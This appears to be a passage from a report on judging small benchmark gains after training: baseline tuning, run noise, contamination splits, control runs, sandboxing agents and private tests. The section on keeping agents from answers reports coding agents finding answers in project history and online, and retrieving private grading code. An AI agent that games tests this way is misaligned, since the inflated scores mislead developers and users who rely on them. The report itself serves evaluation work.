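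### Tuning both versions equally

Understated baselines have inflated many reported gains, so the model should be tested as carefully before training as after it, though this does not always require identical settings. NAAIMES recommends that the scoring rules always be the same, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Hochlehnert and colleagues likewise recommend choosing the best temperature for each model and keeping it fixed across tasks.

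*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It tests Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained further for coding agents, on SWE-bench Verified, and averages each score over ten runs. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with the R2E-Gym scaffold, while none of the models had trained with nano-agent.

| Scaffold | Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE-preview | Gain |
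|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | As each developer suggests | 23.9% | 34.4% | 10.5 |
| R2E-Gym | 0 for both | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 |
| nano-agent | 0 for both | 16.4% | 20.4% | 4.0 |

In R2E-Gym, training brought a gain of more than 10 points at the suggested temperatures, but testing both models at temperature zero would make the same training look harmful. Because a single shared setting can mislead in this way, a fair procedure is to try the same range of settings on both models, with the same number of attempts, and report which settings gave the best scores.

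The developer should do this tuning on items that are not in the final test. NAAIMES calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rough starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final result. On SWE-bench Verified, that would leave only 100 to 150 tasks for the final test, too few to detect a gain smaller than 10 to 13 points at 20% disagreement. To test a claimed 3-point gain, it would be better to tune on an older public benchmark and save all the newer items for the final comparison.

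The models being compared also need the same computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. The system stopped some programs during brief peaks in memory use when limits were strict, and generous limits also let the model install large software packages that would not otherwise have fitted. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

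Even the list of tasks can differ between versions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical problems. A model that solves 70% of those 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, so comparing its 70% with another model's score on all 500 tasks could create a false 3-point gain or hide a real one.

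Carefully tuning prompts for both versions roughly doubles the work, because the developer must also tune them for the model being replaced. There is also no clear point at which to stop, because nobody can know whether a better prompt exists for either version.

### Repeated runs and repeated training

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs from three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. When they repeated the whole benchmark ten times without changing anything, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A 3-point gain between single runs could therefore be noise. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because small differences in how computers carry out the calculations can still change a model's output.

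*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs reproduces both figures:

runs per version = 2 × (2.80 × 1.5 / gain)²

For a 3-point gain, this gives four runs of SWE-bench Verified, or 2,000 attempts, per version. That is enough to show that the new version is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it is better at coding tasks of this kind, because rerunning the same tasks does not reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

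Miller gives a formula for the broader claim that includes both sources of noise:

detectable gain = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ₁²/k + σ₂²/k) / n]

Here ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from item to item, σ₁² and σ₂² are the average noise in each version's answers, and k is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the last two terms. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5, and no number of runs could bring it below 6.6.

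Under the same assumptions, the limit for a 30-item contest is 17 points. Those assumptions include a moderate correlation of 0.5 between the two models' strengths. Two checkpoints of one model should be more alike, but even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a limit of nearly 7 points.

Ten runs per version might be enough on SWE-bench Verified. If noise in the answers accounts for four fifths of the variance behind the 20% disagreement, ten runs lower the smallest detectable gain from 5.6 points to 3.0. If noise accounts for only half of the variance, the smallest detectable gain falls to 4.2 points. Runs in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment averaged about 426,000 tokens per task, so running both versions ten times on all 500 tasks would use roughly 4.3 billion tokens.

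These runs can establish that one checkpoint is better than another, but not whether the training would help again. A developer who claims that a training method works needs to repeat the training with different seeds, as *PolyRoute* recommends for gains of a few points. This may be too expensive for a large model. Repeating it on a smaller model is cheaper, but the method may work differently there.

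### New questions and suspect ones

A set of 1,700 items should include many written after the developer finished collecting training data. If the gain comes from ability, it should appear on these items too. Comparing the gains on old and new items takes more data than measuring either one, because both are uncertain. To detect that a 3-point gain on old items disappears on new ones, the developer would need about 3,500 of each if results before and after training differ on 20% of items. With only a few hundred new items, similar gains on both sets are weak evidence that leaks played no part.

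Writing new items probably takes more resources than any other step for web-search tests. If each question took as much computing as each of EvoBrowseComp's 800 did, 1,700 questions would take about 85,000 GPU hours, and they would be new to only one generation of models.

The developer can also search its training data for the test items and report the gain separately for items with and without a match. Suppose 300 of 1,700 items have a match. The new version solves 51 more items than the old one, a gain of 3 points, but 30 of those 51 are matched items. The gain is therefore 10 points on matched items and 1.5 points on the rest. If the two versions get different results on 20% of items, both overall and among the unmatched items, the overall gain is 2.8 standard errors, which is clearly more than luck, but the gain on unmatched items is only 1.3 standard errors.

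This split is fair only if the developer marks the suspect items without looking at the results. If it marks items because only the new version solves them, it will count real improvements as leaks. The developer also can't be certain that the clean group is clean. In the MuSR experiment, near-duplicates of half the puzzles raised scores on the other half just as much.

### Controls for the training itself

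More test items can show that a gain is real, but not which part of the training produced it. To find that out, the developer needs to train comparison models, such as one that starts from the same checkpoint but gets random rewards. If that model improves by the same amount, the correct rewards probably taught the original model little.

Intermediate results are harder to use. If random rewards produce 2 points of a 3-point gain, only 1 point can be attributed to the correct rewards. Confirming a 1-point difference takes about 15,700 items, nine times as many as a 3-point difference. Each control run also costs about as much as the original training stage, and the developer needs several of them, so the control is most practical for a small model or a short training run.

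The developer can also apply its method to a model from another family. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, random rewards raised Qwen's scores but not Llama's, a difference that tests on Qwen alone would have missed. OLMo is a good choice because anyone can search its training data for leaks. If the method fails on the second model, the gain may have depended on something particular to the first, such as memorised questions or a helpful habit. But the second model might be too weak to benefit, so one failure does not prove the original gain false.

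### Keeping agents away from the answers

Better-trained agents are also better at finding answers they were not supposed to see. Cursor, which makes programming tools, ran coding benchmarks in a stricter harness that hid each project's later history and blocked internet access except to sites for installing software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, this lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 1 point, Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 7.5 points. Any gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would therefore be more than 8 points smaller in the stricter harness than in the standard one.

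Copying may not explain the whole difference, because blocking the internet also cuts off documentation that a programmer might reasonably consult. Cursor also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own private benchmark, CursorBench. But the effect is large enough that a developer claiming a 3-point gain on a public coding test needs to run both versions of the model in isolation.

NAAIMES recommends turning off internet access wherever a task does not require it, keeping complete records of every run, and using a language model to search those records for cheating. People should check a sample of the language model's verdicts. The developer also has to protect the grading code, since agents under test retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Isolation takes engineering work to set up and maintain, and it does not stop the tested model from using answers it learned in training.

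The NAAIMES guidance formally covers only simpler automated tests, although many of its practices also apply to agents. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the checklist whose makers found that an idle agent could pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks. That checklist covers whether a task requires the skill it is meant to test and whether a pass means the agent succeeded. A developer can check the scoring with little effort by running one agent that does nothing and another that gives careless answers. If either scores well, repeated runs and larger samples will make the score more precise without fixing the flaw in the test.

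### The dispute over private tests

Developers disagree with some of their critics about whether the best tests should be public. After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said it would invest in privately written benchmarks and asked others to do the same. Its example was GDPval, for which experts from various occupations write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This avoids both public answers and narrow automatic tests. OpenAI admits that this approach takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary.

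When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it called for coding benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for evaluation. Such tasks can state everything the tests require, whereas tasks taken from old software projects come with descriptions and tests that people wrote for colleagues who could ask questions.

Cursor argues that private tests allow more realistic work. If the code has never been public, an agent can use the internet and the project's history as a programmer would, without finding the answer there.

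Ganhotra wants every score, including those on companies' own benchmarks, to have an audit trail that covers task reviews, leak prevention, the unstated details the tests require, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would also include a separate score for that part. He is concerned that a reader, such as an engineering director, might see 70% in a sales presentation and reorganise a team around the model without knowing that some of the passes may come from memory.

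A company could keep its tasks secret and still publish how many there are, how many reviewers examined each one, and how many tasks they rejected. It could also give each task a code number and list each model version's result on it, so that readers could run McNemar's test themselves.

The unstated requirements are harder to publish. If a hidden test accepts only a function called get_annotation, publishing that name gives away part of the solution. The company could instead fix the task description, or release such details when it retires the task. Until then, readers have to take the company's word that the tests are fair. Keeping a test private also doesn't prevent it from becoming too easy, as Akhtar and colleagues found for the few private benchmarks in their sample.

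### Who could check a private test

An outside organisation could inspect the tasks and run the models without publishing either. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. Data providers supply a task and unpublished data, and developers submit models. NIST then runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. The developers never see the data, so they cannot train on it.

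The programme described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* cannot yet settle a claim about coding or mathematics, because its first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and it will accept very few additions in its first phase.

A tester who sends private questions to a company's servers reveals them to the company, while a company that gives a tester its model's weights risks losing control of them. A research agreement that NIST's AI centre has signed with the non-profit OpenMined may help. According to NIST (2026), the work is meant to satisfy AI developers and data owners while meeting evaluators' scientific standards.

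Outsiders can already repeat public tests. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked its SWE-Bench Pro setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4, then documented its hardware and contributed fixes to the testing software. Repeating a test can reveal a faulty harness or a lucky run, but not memorised answers, because they would raise both the original score and the repeated one.

To check the 3-point claim, outsiders would also need the checkpoint from just before the reinforcement-learning stage, which companies seldom release. A developer that wants its claim confirmed could give an outside evaluator temporary access to the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

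### What a merged index adds

Some organisations combine many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, estimates a general ability for each model from its results on many tests, adjusting for each test's difficulty. Combining scores reduces noise. Suppose a model gains 3 points on each of ten benchmarks, and each gain has a standard error of 2 points. No single gain is statistically significant, but if the errors are independent, the average gain has a standard error of 0.6 points and is almost five standard errors above zero.

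An index that averages several benchmarks is less useful when the training was meant to improve one skill. A 3-point gain on one of ten equally weighted benchmarks raises the average by 0.3 points, which readers would not notice. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the tests share. If leaked answers add 2 points on every benchmark, they add 2 points to the average, and the average's small standard error makes the result look more reliable than it is.

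Whoever runs an index has to replace benchmarks that fail, as Artificial Analysis did with SWE-Bench Pro. Because these replacements can change scores, the developer has to test the checkpoints from before and after training on the same version of the index.
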